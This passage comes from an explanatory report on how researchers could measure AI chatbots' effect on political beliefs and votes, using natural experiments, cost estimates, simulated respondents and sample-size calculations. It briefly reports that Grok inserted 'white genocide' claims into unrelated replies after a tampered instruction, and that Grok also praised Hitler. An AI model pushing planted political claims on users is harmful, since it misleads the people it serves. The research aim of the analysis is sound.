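The estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points, and comparisons within the same county are consistent with no effect. The estimate also applies only to people who watch more because of the channel's number, who may be easier to persuade than devoted viewers or people who never watch.

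Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers' politics move toward those of the channels they watch. According to the model, Fox News added 0.46 points to the national Republican vote in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The estimated share of initially Democratic viewers it persuaded was 58 percent in 2000 and 28 percent in 2008. These figures depend on the assumption that viewers move toward their channels' politics, so they are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate.

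### AI events that could serve as experiments

Fox News suited these methods because it arrived in some places before others, stayed for years and reached people who voted in elections with published local results. The table compares five possible natural experiments for AI on the same points.

| Event | Who was exposed | For how long | Possible comparison group | Outcomes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
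| Grok's "white genocide" replies, 2025 | People who asked Grok a question on X or read its reply | A few hours | People who asked shortly before or after | Posts on X |
| New instructions or a new political lean | Users of that chatbot | Days to years | Users of other chatbots | Occasional opinion polls |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | People in Italy, who lost access | About four weeks | People in similar countries | Opinion polls, but no national election |
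| Service outages | Users of one service | Usually hours | The same users at other times | Online sales, rarely votes |
| Uneven adoption | People in places where AI is popular | Years | People in places where it is less popular | Election results, polls and sales |

The first four are sudden but mostly brief or hard to link to votes. Uneven adoption has lasted long enough to affect elections, but it is not accidental.

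### A few hours of Grok

The Grok replies described earlier began after someone changed the chatbot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, according to a statement by its maker, xAI. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces the statement. xAI called the change unauthorized and said it had bypassed the normal code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

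The timing is ideal for a natural experiment because users did not know the change was coming. People who asked Grok about baseball just before the change should therefore resemble people who asked just after. If both groups had answered survey questions about South Africa a week later, the difference between their answers would have been a reasonable estimate of the replies' effect. No published study appears to include such a survey.

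Few people probably saw any one Grok reply. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March 7 to May 28, 2025, a period that includes the episode. A typical reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 77 percent of users appeared in the sample only once, though a sample misses some repeat use.

These figures don't give the total audience. The 44 views are a median, so a few replies may have reached far more people. Some of the replies from May 14 may also be missing. SpaceDaily reported that X users noticed Grok's controversial posts disappearing after a backlash, and Bobek and colleagues excluded exchanges they could no longer retrieve.

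Suppose 100,000 American adults read one of the replies and 2 percent of them, or 2,000 people, came to believe the claim. A national poll of 10,000 adults would include only about four of those readers and probably none whom Grok had persuaded. Only a survey of people who used Grok that morning could detect the effect.

Such a survey would still have trouble separating the effect of the replies from the effect of news about them, because within days people in both groups could have read that Grok was malfunctioning. The replies were also unusually clumsy as persuasion, since someone who asks about a baseball player and gets an answer about South Africa has good reason to distrust it. The episode would therefore tell us little about a chatbot that argues subtly for months.

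### When a company changes the instructions

Deliberate changes to a chatbot may last longer. After the May episode, xAI published Grok's instructions on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025), so outsiders can date later changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see such instructions, describes several changes within one week. One on July 12, 2025, told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

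Researchers could compare how the opinions of Grok users and ChatGPT users changed after that date. This would assume parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That would be hard to defend because of other events around that time. Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in some of its replies that week, and xAI had taken it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact. Musk was also quarreling publicly with President Trump that summer, which could have changed the views of his admirers on X regardless of what Grok wrote.

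A change in the audience can also look like persuasion. A chatbot might have 50 liberal and 50 conservative users. If the company makes it more conservative and 10 liberals leave in protest, conservatives will make up 56 percent of its users, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this mistake by surveying the same people before and after the change, including those who leave.

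The wording of an instruction doesn't show how much persuasion users received, either. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, the assistant raised its subject far less often than the tests had predicted. To measure a change in a chatbot's political lean, researchers would need to send it the same questions regularly, then find out how often real users asked anything similar. Usually only the company can supply data on what users asked.

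### Bans and outages

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. This looks like a good case for difference-in-differences, because people in Spain and France kept access. Economists have used the ban to study programmers, whose daily work on GitHub leaves a detailed public record.

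Public opinion is measured much less precisely. Suppose pollsters question 1,000 people in Italy and 1,000 in Spain before Italy's ChatGPT ban, and new samples of the same size during it. Support for a policy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points in each poll. The difference-in-differences estimate combines the errors of all four polls, so its margin is about 6 points. If 10 percent of Italians had been using ChatGPT and losing it changed support among them by 5 points, national support would move by only half a point, well within that margin.

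The ban also stopped new conversations without undoing the effects of earlier ones. If ChatGPT's influence in Italy had built up to a steady level and then faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect did in the 707-issue study, the effect measurable after a month without ChatGPT would have been only about 60 percent of the total. Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and others could use search engines or rival chatbots. Even a precise estimate would measure the effect of losing a general assistant in 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots and nobody had set ChatGPT to campaign for a side.

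Outages are more common than bans, but they usually last only hours, too short a time for a belief formed over months to fade. They are better suited to studying purchases. Suppose an online shop's assistant fails on a Tuesday afternoon. The shop could compare its sales per visitor that afternoon with those on other Tuesday afternoons, then subtract the corresponding change on a sister site whose assistant kept working. If sales per visitor fall by 4 percent on the first site and rise by 1 percent on the second, the outage reduced the first site's sales per visitor by about 5 percent.

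That estimate would be wrong if a rush of visitors caused the outage. A holiday sale, for example, could overload the assistant and also attract bargain hunters who buy either more or less than ordinary customers. The shop would have to check that the failure had some other cause, such as a fault at a distant data center.

An outage on Election Day would be the most promising natural experiment for votes, because people discuss voting with chatbots much more than usual that day. But election offices usually publish totals for the whole day, which combine votes cast during the outage with those cast before or after it. Many people would also have voted by mail already. Voters who couldn't reach one chatbot could open another within a minute, so the outage would have a smaller effect than having no chatbot at all.

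### Comparing places that use AI more or less

Uneven chatbot adoption looks most like the spread of Fox News. Some counties use chatbots much more than others, the difference lasts for years, and every county reports its votes. But people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, whereas residents had little say in when their cable company added Fox News.

A county with many young graduates will probably use AI heavily, and its voting may also change because of housing costs, migration or a new university. In the Fox News study, the unadjusted estimate had the wrong sign, and the researchers could correct it partly because they knew which features of a cable system affected whether it carried the channel. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why one person uses a chatbot for politics and a similar neighbor doesn't.

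An instrument could solve this problem, but good ones are hard to find. Faster broadband might lead more people to use chatbots, for instance, but it also brings them more online video, news and social media. Researchers who compared fast and slow areas would attribute the effects of all these to AI. A better instrument might be a technical delay that led a search engine to add AI answers in some regions before others, as long as the search engine changed nothing else at the same time.

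Even with a perfect instrument, the effect may be too small to detect. DellaVigna and Kaplan's within-district estimate, based on thousands of towns, had a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If 8 percent of adults use chatbots for election information, as in the American survey described earlier, chatbots would have to shift those users' votes by almost 4 points in one direction to exceed that margin. This assumes that nobody in the comparison towns uses chatbots this way. If use were 10 percent in some towns and 6 percent in others, the shift would have to be about 7.5 points.

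Chatbots may also push different users in different directions. Every Fox News viewer in a given hour saw the same program, but two people who ask a chatbot about immigration can get different answers. If a chatbot makes one user more liberal and another more conservative, their votes can cancel out, and researchers would find no net effect in the county's results.

### What researchers have estimated so far

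No natural experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured AI's effect on votes or beliefs in a whole population. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also says that evidence on how real chatbot use affects political beliefs is hard to find.

Wang, Anbu Durai and colleagues come close to measuring an effect across a whole population in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, which analyzes millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum around the release of ChatGPT. After the release, liberal authors posted more liberal comments and conservative authors posted more conservative ones, while hostility declined. The researchers attribute the growing divide to ChatGPT's tendency to echo the post it is answering, rather than to unusually persuasive or extreme writing.

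Comments are an imperfect measure of beliefs, especially when a chatbot may have written them. Suppose Carol, a moderate liberal, asks ChatGPT to improve her reply to a strongly liberal post. The new reply may be more liberal than she is, and she may post it without changing her views. ChatGPT also became available three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, when political discussion was changing anyway, so the estimate depends on how well Wang and colleagues separated ChatGPT's effect from those other changes. The estimate also covers only one forum, whose members are unlikely to resemble the electorate.

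*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* uses a natural experiment to study how a political event affects people's conversations with AI, rather than how AI affects people. It compares conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. The announcement did not greatly change how often Americans discussed politics with AI, but their political messages became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme. Similar conversations outside the United States did not change in this way.

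Researchers can't measure AI persuasion simply by matching chatbot conversations with votes. People who express strong views to a chatbot may vote differently from others, but the election may have prompted their conversations rather than the conversations changing their votes. Researchers need a change in AI use that did not come from politics, along with records of who was exposed and how they voted. Companies hold most of the exposure records, and secret ballots hide individual votes.

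### What studies of influence campaigns measured

Researchers know more about some covert political campaigns because they can find the accounts or websites involved. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to write articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found these articles about as persuasive as earlier ones.

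This is evidence that AI made propaganda easier to produce without making it less convincing. But the before-and-after comparison of the site's output did not include a similar site that didn't use AI, and war broke out between Israel and Hamas the following month, which gave news sites more to write about. The survey participants also had to read the articles, whereas most voters may never have seen them. Wack and colleagues did not measure votes, or whether the site's actual readers changed their minds.

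*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans repeatedly during the 2016 election and linked each person's answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feed. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

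One percent of users, about 15 people in a sample of this size, accounted for 70 percent of exposure to the Russian accounts. Exposure was also concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. Most users saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. A large effect through Twitter is therefore unlikely, but a sample of 1,500 could easily miss a small one.

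In Eady and colleagues' study, people's exposure depended on whom they chose to follow, so it was not a natural experiment. They compared changes in each person's views over time, which removes fixed differences between people but not differences in how their views were already changing. Their results also predate modern chatbots. An AI campaign could write far more posts or answer each reader individually, but it would still have to reach people who weren't already on its side.

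## Can calculation or simulation replace an experiment on a population?

Researchers who can't run an experiment on a whole electorate can still estimate how AI persuasion would affect it, either by multiplying together numbers from smaller studies or by having a language model imitate the voters. Both methods cost far less than a trial with real voters, but their accuracy depends on the numbers used in the calculation and on how closely the model's responses match people's.

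### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used their 2025 experiments to calculate whether a campaign would get more for its money from a chatbot or from video advertising. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers took 5 points as the lasting effect of both, then worked out what it would cost to reach people:

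**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached**

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook, inviting people to talk to it. The advertisements cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Including 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs $74.

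A second advertisement offered people $1 to talk with the chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, but in 59 percent of the resulting chats, the person wrote nothing. In 102 chats the person wrote at least once, and in 73 at least twice. Chen and colleagues counted the 102, which gives $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter. Counting only the 73 chats would bring the cost per persuaded voter back up to about $73. Their lowest cost per persuaded voter, $48, is for people recruited through Prolific, where a conversation costs $2.39.

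For the video, they used campaign practitioners' estimate of $50 per thousand views on YouTube, or 5 cents a view. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and pay attention, which YouTube viewers don't, so the researchers cut its effect to 1 percent of the survey result, from 5 points to 0.05. At that rate it takes 2,000 views to persuade one person, at a cost of $100. The version published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same figures, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

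The 5 points are a change in support for a tuition policy in a follow-up survey. Nobody checked whether it changed how anyone voted, so "persuaded voter" overstates what the money buys.

### One assumption decides which is cheaper

The 1 percent figure comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues told them that an immigration video had moved opinion by 16 points in a survey experiment, then asked how much of that effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

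The table shows what happens when both effects shrink by the same proportion. The chatbot figures use the $3.68 conversation.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Cost per persuaded voter, video | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.70 | $120 |
| 14% (median estimate) | $7 | $530 |
| 1% (lowest estimate) | $100 | $7,400 |

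Chen and colleagues compared the video in the bottom row with the chatbot in the top row. Within any row, the video is about 74 times cheaper, because a view costs 5 cents and a conversation $3.68. Even with its full survey effect, the chatbot is cheaper only if less than about 1.4 percent of the video's effect remains.

The chatbot's effect needs some reduction too, but perhaps less than the video's, because someone who writes to a chatbot has given it some attention, while a video can play with nobody watching. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that Prolific participants engaged more than people who came from Meta. The typical participant in the first experiment wrote about 98 words over four turns, yet the $74 figure is calculated as if anyone on Meta who wrote a single message showed the full survey effect. Nobody has measured how large the reduction should be.

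The price of advertising matters too. By Google's own figures, YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would bring the video's cost down to between $5 and $16 even with the 1 percent assumption. The calculation also counts some fading twice, because the experts' estimates already included a day of it and the researchers applied them to an effect that had been fading for five weeks. However, the calculation favors the video by combining the lasting effect of a three-minute film with the price of ordinary, shorter advertisements. Advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds worked about as well as the chatbot in the second experiment, but the researchers measured their effect only right after viewing.

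These details matter more than sampling error. If the 5-point effect is correct, a standard calculation gives a range of about $57 to $97 for the true cost of persuading a voter with the unpaid Meta advertisement, even with only 55 conversations. But the video's cost varies by a factor of 60 between the experts' lowest and highest estimates.

The assumption also affects which method could win more votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, while showing the $1 chatbot offer to 130 million Americans could gain 57,000. If 14 percent of the survey effect remains for both, YouTube advertising would gain 294,000 votes and the chatbot about 8,000.

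Making conversations cheaper would narrow the cost gap between chatbots and video much further than making chatbots more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as a human video on the tuition question, but with equal discounts, the video would still be almost 50 times cheaper per persuaded voter. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to advertise for conversations, so each may cost it only the 5 cents of computing, the same as a view of the video. But Velez and colleagues found that few such conversations offer a natural opening for the argument.

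### The formula with measured values

The formula for a population shift, given in the first section with invented numbers, can also use measured ones. About 0.9 percent of the people who saw the $1 offer exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. The open conversation about basic income raised support by 21 percentage points. In the study with champion debaters, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later. Together these give

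**0.009 × 21 × 0.15 = 0.03 percentage points**

or about 280 votes in an electorate of one million. The calculation treats every lasting change of opinion as a vote and assumes no opposing campaign, so the true figure would probably be lower with the same inputs.

Other studies give very different values for each term. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the other two as above.

| Term | Low value | Shift, in points | High value | Shift, in points |
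|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 0.4%, who wrote to the chatbot after the unpaid advertisement | 0.01 | 8%, the share of US adults using chatbots for election information | 0.25 |
| Effect on those exposed | 2.1 points, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on stated votes in 2024 | 0.003 | 26.2 points, Claude's effect when arguing for liberal policies | 0.04 |
| Share persisting | 15%, as above | 0.03 | 60%, three weeks after the social media test | 0.11 |

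The shift is about 0.001 points if every term takes its low value and about 1.3 points, roughly a thousand times as large, if every term takes its high value. A shift of 1.3 points could decide a close election, while one of 0.001 points would be too small to detect in any election.

All three terms are unlikely to be at an extreme at once. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by picking a random value for each term, multiplying the values, and repeating the process thousands of times. Suppose each range in the table covers 95 percent of the plausible values, with values near the middle more likely, and the terms vary independently. Then 95 percent of the results would fall between about 0.005 and 0.3 points. Exposure would account for about half of the uncertainty, the effect on those exposed for about a third, and persistence for about a tenth. On these assumptions, one more study would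 reduce the uncertainty most by measuring how many people have such conversations.

The simulation can't make the ranges more accurate. The 8 percent, for example, counts everyone who asks a chatbot about the election, and most of them probably never hear a sustained argument for one side. The 15 percent is also uncertain, because the confidence interval in the debater study runs from about 3 to 26 percent.

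The inputs also come from different people and issues. The 0.9 percent comes from Meta users who could earn $1 by discussing college tuition in March 2025. The 21 points come from registered voters in three states who discussed basic income with a chatbot inside a survey, after using a different assistant for 12 weeks. The 15 percent comes from online panelists who discussed British policies. Multiplying these numbers assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as the registered voters were, and that their new opinions fade as slowly as those in the British study.

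Even within one study, how much of an effect lasts can depend on the measure. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot's effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.363 to 0.206 over five weeks, so 57 percent remained. Its effect on the share of people supporting in-state tuition fell from about 13 to about 5 percentage points, so less than 40 percent remained. Applying the 57 percent figure to votes would overstate the lasting effect by about half.

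The calculation is more reliable for ruling out large effects than for estimating small ones, because setting an upper limit requires only a count of conversations. If 0.9 percent of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot and none of them influences anyone else, the chatbot can't change more than 0.9 percent of votes, even if it persuades everyone it talks to.

### Asking a model instead of people

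When nobody has measured an input, a researcher may try to estimate it with a language model. The researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 54-year-old nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican, includes a campaign message in the prompt, and asks how much this voter supports a policy. The researcher asks again without the message, repeats this for thousands of invented voters, and takes the average difference as the message's effect. Researchers often call this silicon sampling.

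Early results were encouraging but uneven. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues (2023) found evidence that models could match the survey answers of demographic groups, while Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found large mismatches for some groups and topics. Aher and colleagues (2023) had models take part in classic economics and psychology experiments. Some results matched the originals and others were systematically distorted, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025).

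The largest test of whether models can predict experimental results used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar and colleagues, found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's combined forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering the results. The team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85.

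GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of the effects. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology writes that it estimated them at around twice their real size. A researcher could halve a model's estimates if it always doubled the effect, but the error may differ for a new kind of treatment, and finding out requires an experiment with people.

The predictions also had low correlations with the results of field experiments and with differences between groups, such as men and women, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). These are the predictions that matter most for a population estimate. The system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78 percent accuracy. It did worst on experiments involving ethnicity, social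 norms and ethical dilemmas, all of which come up in political campaigns.

A campaign choosing between messages can still use such a model, because it only needs to know which message works best. People spreading false health claims can use one in the same way. Bickley describes how Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank existing ones.

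### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Companies that sell simulated respondents, and researchers who use them, often check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers. The answers can pass this check even when the effect estimated from them is wrong. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 among people who saw no message and 52 among people who saw one, an effect of 2 points. A model that produces averages of 60 and 62 is 10 points too high on both, but its estimate of the effect is correct. A model that produces 49 and 53 is within a point on both, but its estimate of the effect is 4 points, twice the true effect.

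*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how much this matters with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared their predictions with those of two ordinary regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers.

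| Average error, in scale points | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| The effect of a message | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. An error of 9 points is about as large as the average effect of a conversation in the 707-issue study, so a model with that error could easily predict a strong effect for a chatbot that persuades nobody.

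Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the simulated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of how similar people had answered, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the errors in the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Telling the models to reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms reduced the errors in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but did not consistently make the answers more realistic. A researcher without a real experiment to check the effects against would probably have chosen the instructions that made those effects less accurate.

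The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, how much a message changed belief was almost unrelated to how much it changed action (a correlation of −0.03 across the messages). In the simulations, the correlation reached 0.82. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the simulated attitudes generally shifted to match, but the simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. Simulating the petition experiments this way would probably have hidden the gap they found between changing attitudes and getting signatures.

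Li and Ji used small, inexpensive models, and the best models of late 2026 may do better, though a newer model's results on persuasion suggest progress may be slow.

### Do models find the same arguments convincing?

Chen, Chen and Li compared models with people on individual arguments. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from older posts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. They then had eight models play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed "their" mind.

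Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54 percent. Predicting what will persuade one stranger is hard, and people might not have done much better. Errors about individuals would also matter less in a population estimate if they canceled out.

The models' errors did not cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80 percent of the replies would change the poster's mind, while GLM-4.7 judged that about 33 percent would. A researcher using Gemini would greatly overestimate how persuasive the arguments were, and one using GLM would greatly underestimate it.

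The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Their answers matched one another considerably more than they matched people's, so averaging the answers of several models would not remove the errors they share.

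Another approach is to model the listener's beliefs explicitly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that splits each of the persuader's messages into claims, uses probability rules to update a network of the listener's beliefs, and then writes the listener's reply. Researchers can therefore see which claim changed the simulated listener's beliefs and when. The study also collected conversations from 171 people, only 24 of whom spoke instead of typing. A sample that small can show that AI persuades people, but not how beliefs change from one message to the next in different parts of the electorate.

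### Simulated societies

The calculations so far assume that voters never talk to each other. Researchers can drop that assumption by simulating a society as a network of software agents that hold opinions and pass arguments along. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses language models as the agents. One agent tries to change the others' beliefs, and the researchers track how its influence spreads, competes with other influences or fades as the agents interact repeatedly. The researchers are studying how AI agents influence each other, which could matter as more agents work together, but how people influence each other is a different question.

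A simple formula shows why the distinction matters. Suppose each person who changes their mind goes on to persuade *r* others on average, each of those persuades *r* more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

**total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − r)**

If *r* is 0.1, conversations among voters raise the 280 votes from the earlier calculation to about 310. The total is 560 if *r* is 0.5 and 2,800 if *r* is 0.9. A simulated society will always produce some value of *r*, but that value comes from the behavior of its agents rather than of real voters.

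Small errors in the agents can therefore become large errors in the total. Suppose everyone who changes their mind repeats the argument to one new person, and real people accept it half the time. Each direct conversion then leads to two conversions in total, counting itself. The total would be five if the agents accepted 80 percent of arguments, and one and a half if they accepted a third. Chen, Chen and Li's eight models differed by about that much on identical replies.

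No published study appears to have compared a simulated society's forecast of AI persuasion with what happened in a real population. Until someone does, these simulations are most useful for questions whose answer is the same for every plausible value of *r*. A researcher could test, for example, whether a campaign gains more by persuading a few people with many friends or the same number of people chosen at random. If persuading people with many friends gains more whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.9, the campaign can choose that plan without knowing *r*, though it needs to know how voters are connected. The size of the gain still depends on *r*, and finding *r* requires data on real people.

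### Combining simulation with real participants

Simulation can also help researchers decide which treatments to test on people, as Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They simulated three foreign-policy experiments in which people made decisions alone or in groups. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as real people, but the simulated effects could be the wrong size. A team with 50 possible arguments could simulate them all and pay for real conversations about the five most promising.

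A more ambitious method uses a small human sample to correct a large simulation:

**corrected effect = simulated effect in the large group + (real effect − simulated effect in the small group)**

Suppose a model's simulation of 100,000 voters gives an effect of 8 points. In an experiment with 1,000 real people the effect is 5 points, but the model's simulation of the same people gives 9. That simulation is 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 8 − 4, or 4 points. If the model's error is the same in both groups, the correction removes it.

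van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when methods of this kind make an estimate more precise, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. By a standard calculation, if predictions and real answers have a correlation of 0.3, the predictions can remove at most 9 percent of the variance, which is like adding about 100 people to a study of 1,000. Asking participants for their opinion beforehand, as most survey experiments on AI persuasion already do, can remove more than 60 percent.

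The corrected estimate also applies only to what the small experiment measured. If its 1,000 participants were paid to talk with a chatbot and answered questions a minute later, the correction gives a better estimate of what would happen if everyone in the large group were paid to do the same. To learn what happens when voters can ignore the chatbot, researchers need a human sample that could also ignore it.

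## What experiment could detect a shift in a whole electorate or market?

Most voters ignore a chatbot when they are free to, so its average effect on everyone who could have used it may be a fraction of a percentage point. Measuring an effect that small requires far more people than a typical survey experiment recruits.

### How many people it takes

Every experimental result is partly luck. The standard error measures roughly how far luck would move the estimate from the true effect if researchers repeated the experiment many times. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a treatment with no effect would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time.

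If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes the estimate below that line as often as above it, and the experiment misses the effect half the time. Researchers usually want to find a real effect at least 80 percent of the time. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the line, since chance pulls an estimate down by more than that only 20 percent of the time. This gives the smallest effect that an experiment would usually find:

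**minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error**

The standard error falls slowly as an experiment grows, and halving it takes four times as many people. For a comparison of two equal groups, or arms, the rule becomes

**people per arm = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect to detect)²**

The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8². We multiply by 2 because both arms add chance error. In an evenly split yes-or-no vote, each voter is scored 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

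| Effect to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.03 points, the shift calculated in the previous section | 44 million |

The same rule applies to sales, which are noisier than votes. In Lewis and Rao's example, spending has a standard deviation of $75, so detecting an extra 35 cents per customer would take about 720,000 people per arm.

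The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues estimated a 1-point shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, with a standard error of 1.36 percentage points. The trial could therefore reliably detect only shifts of about 3.8 points or more. Its estimate is good evidence against a shift of 10 points, but not against one of 2. To detect a 1-point shift reliably, the researchers would have needed about 37,000 people to finish the study instead of 2,566. If voters had joined at the same rate, the researchers would have had to e-mail about 72 million of them.

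### Earlier answers help, and whole towns cost more

Most survey experiments on AI persuasion adjust for people's earlier answers, which reduces the sample size needed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the experiment needs 20,000 people per arm instead of 39,000.

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each participant's views on basic income, as well as their trust in the platform and how much they used it. Without this adjustment, a standard calculation gives a standard error of about 2 points for an evenly split question. The adjustment reduced that error about as much as doubling the number of participants would have. The researchers also grouped people with similar views and habits into blocks of 20 and randomized within each block, so the arms were similar from the start.

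Assigning whole towns instead of individuals increases the number of voters needed. Neighbors share employers, local news and candidates, so a thousand voters in one town provide less information than a thousand scattered across the country. The same sample-size rule applies, but the sample is now a number of towns, and the standard deviation is the spread in vote share between them. If that spread is 7 points, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 770 towns per arm. Adjusting for the last election might reduce the unexplained spread to 3 points, which would lower the requirement to 141 towns per arm. With 1,000 voters in each town, that is still 141,000 people per arm, compared with 39,000 if individuals were assigned.

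Researchers may accept this drawback because election offices publish votes by place, not by person. Assigning whole towns also lets them measure what happens when treated people talk to their neighbors.

### Sixty-one million people and two million people

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly divided every American adult who used the site into three groups. About 60 million people saw a message that encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, and showed the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

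The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message (standard error 0.17). Adding the faces raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" by 2.08 points, five times as much as it raised actual voting, so a study that relied on people's own reports would have greatly overstated the effect. The message without faces had no detectable effect, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of half a point because the standard error was 0.28 points.

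Only 1 percent of the trial's 61 million people were in the group that saw no message, and only about 63,000 of that group had voting records. The trial could therefore reliably detect only effects of about 0.48 percentage points or more, which is larger than the effect it found. When an imprecise trial finds a significant effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Splitting all 6.3 million users with voting records evenly between two groups would have made an effect of about 0.11 points detectable.

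Facebook and academic researchers repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, again found a significant increase in voting, even though such messages usually have less effect in major elections, when many other groups are urging people to vote.

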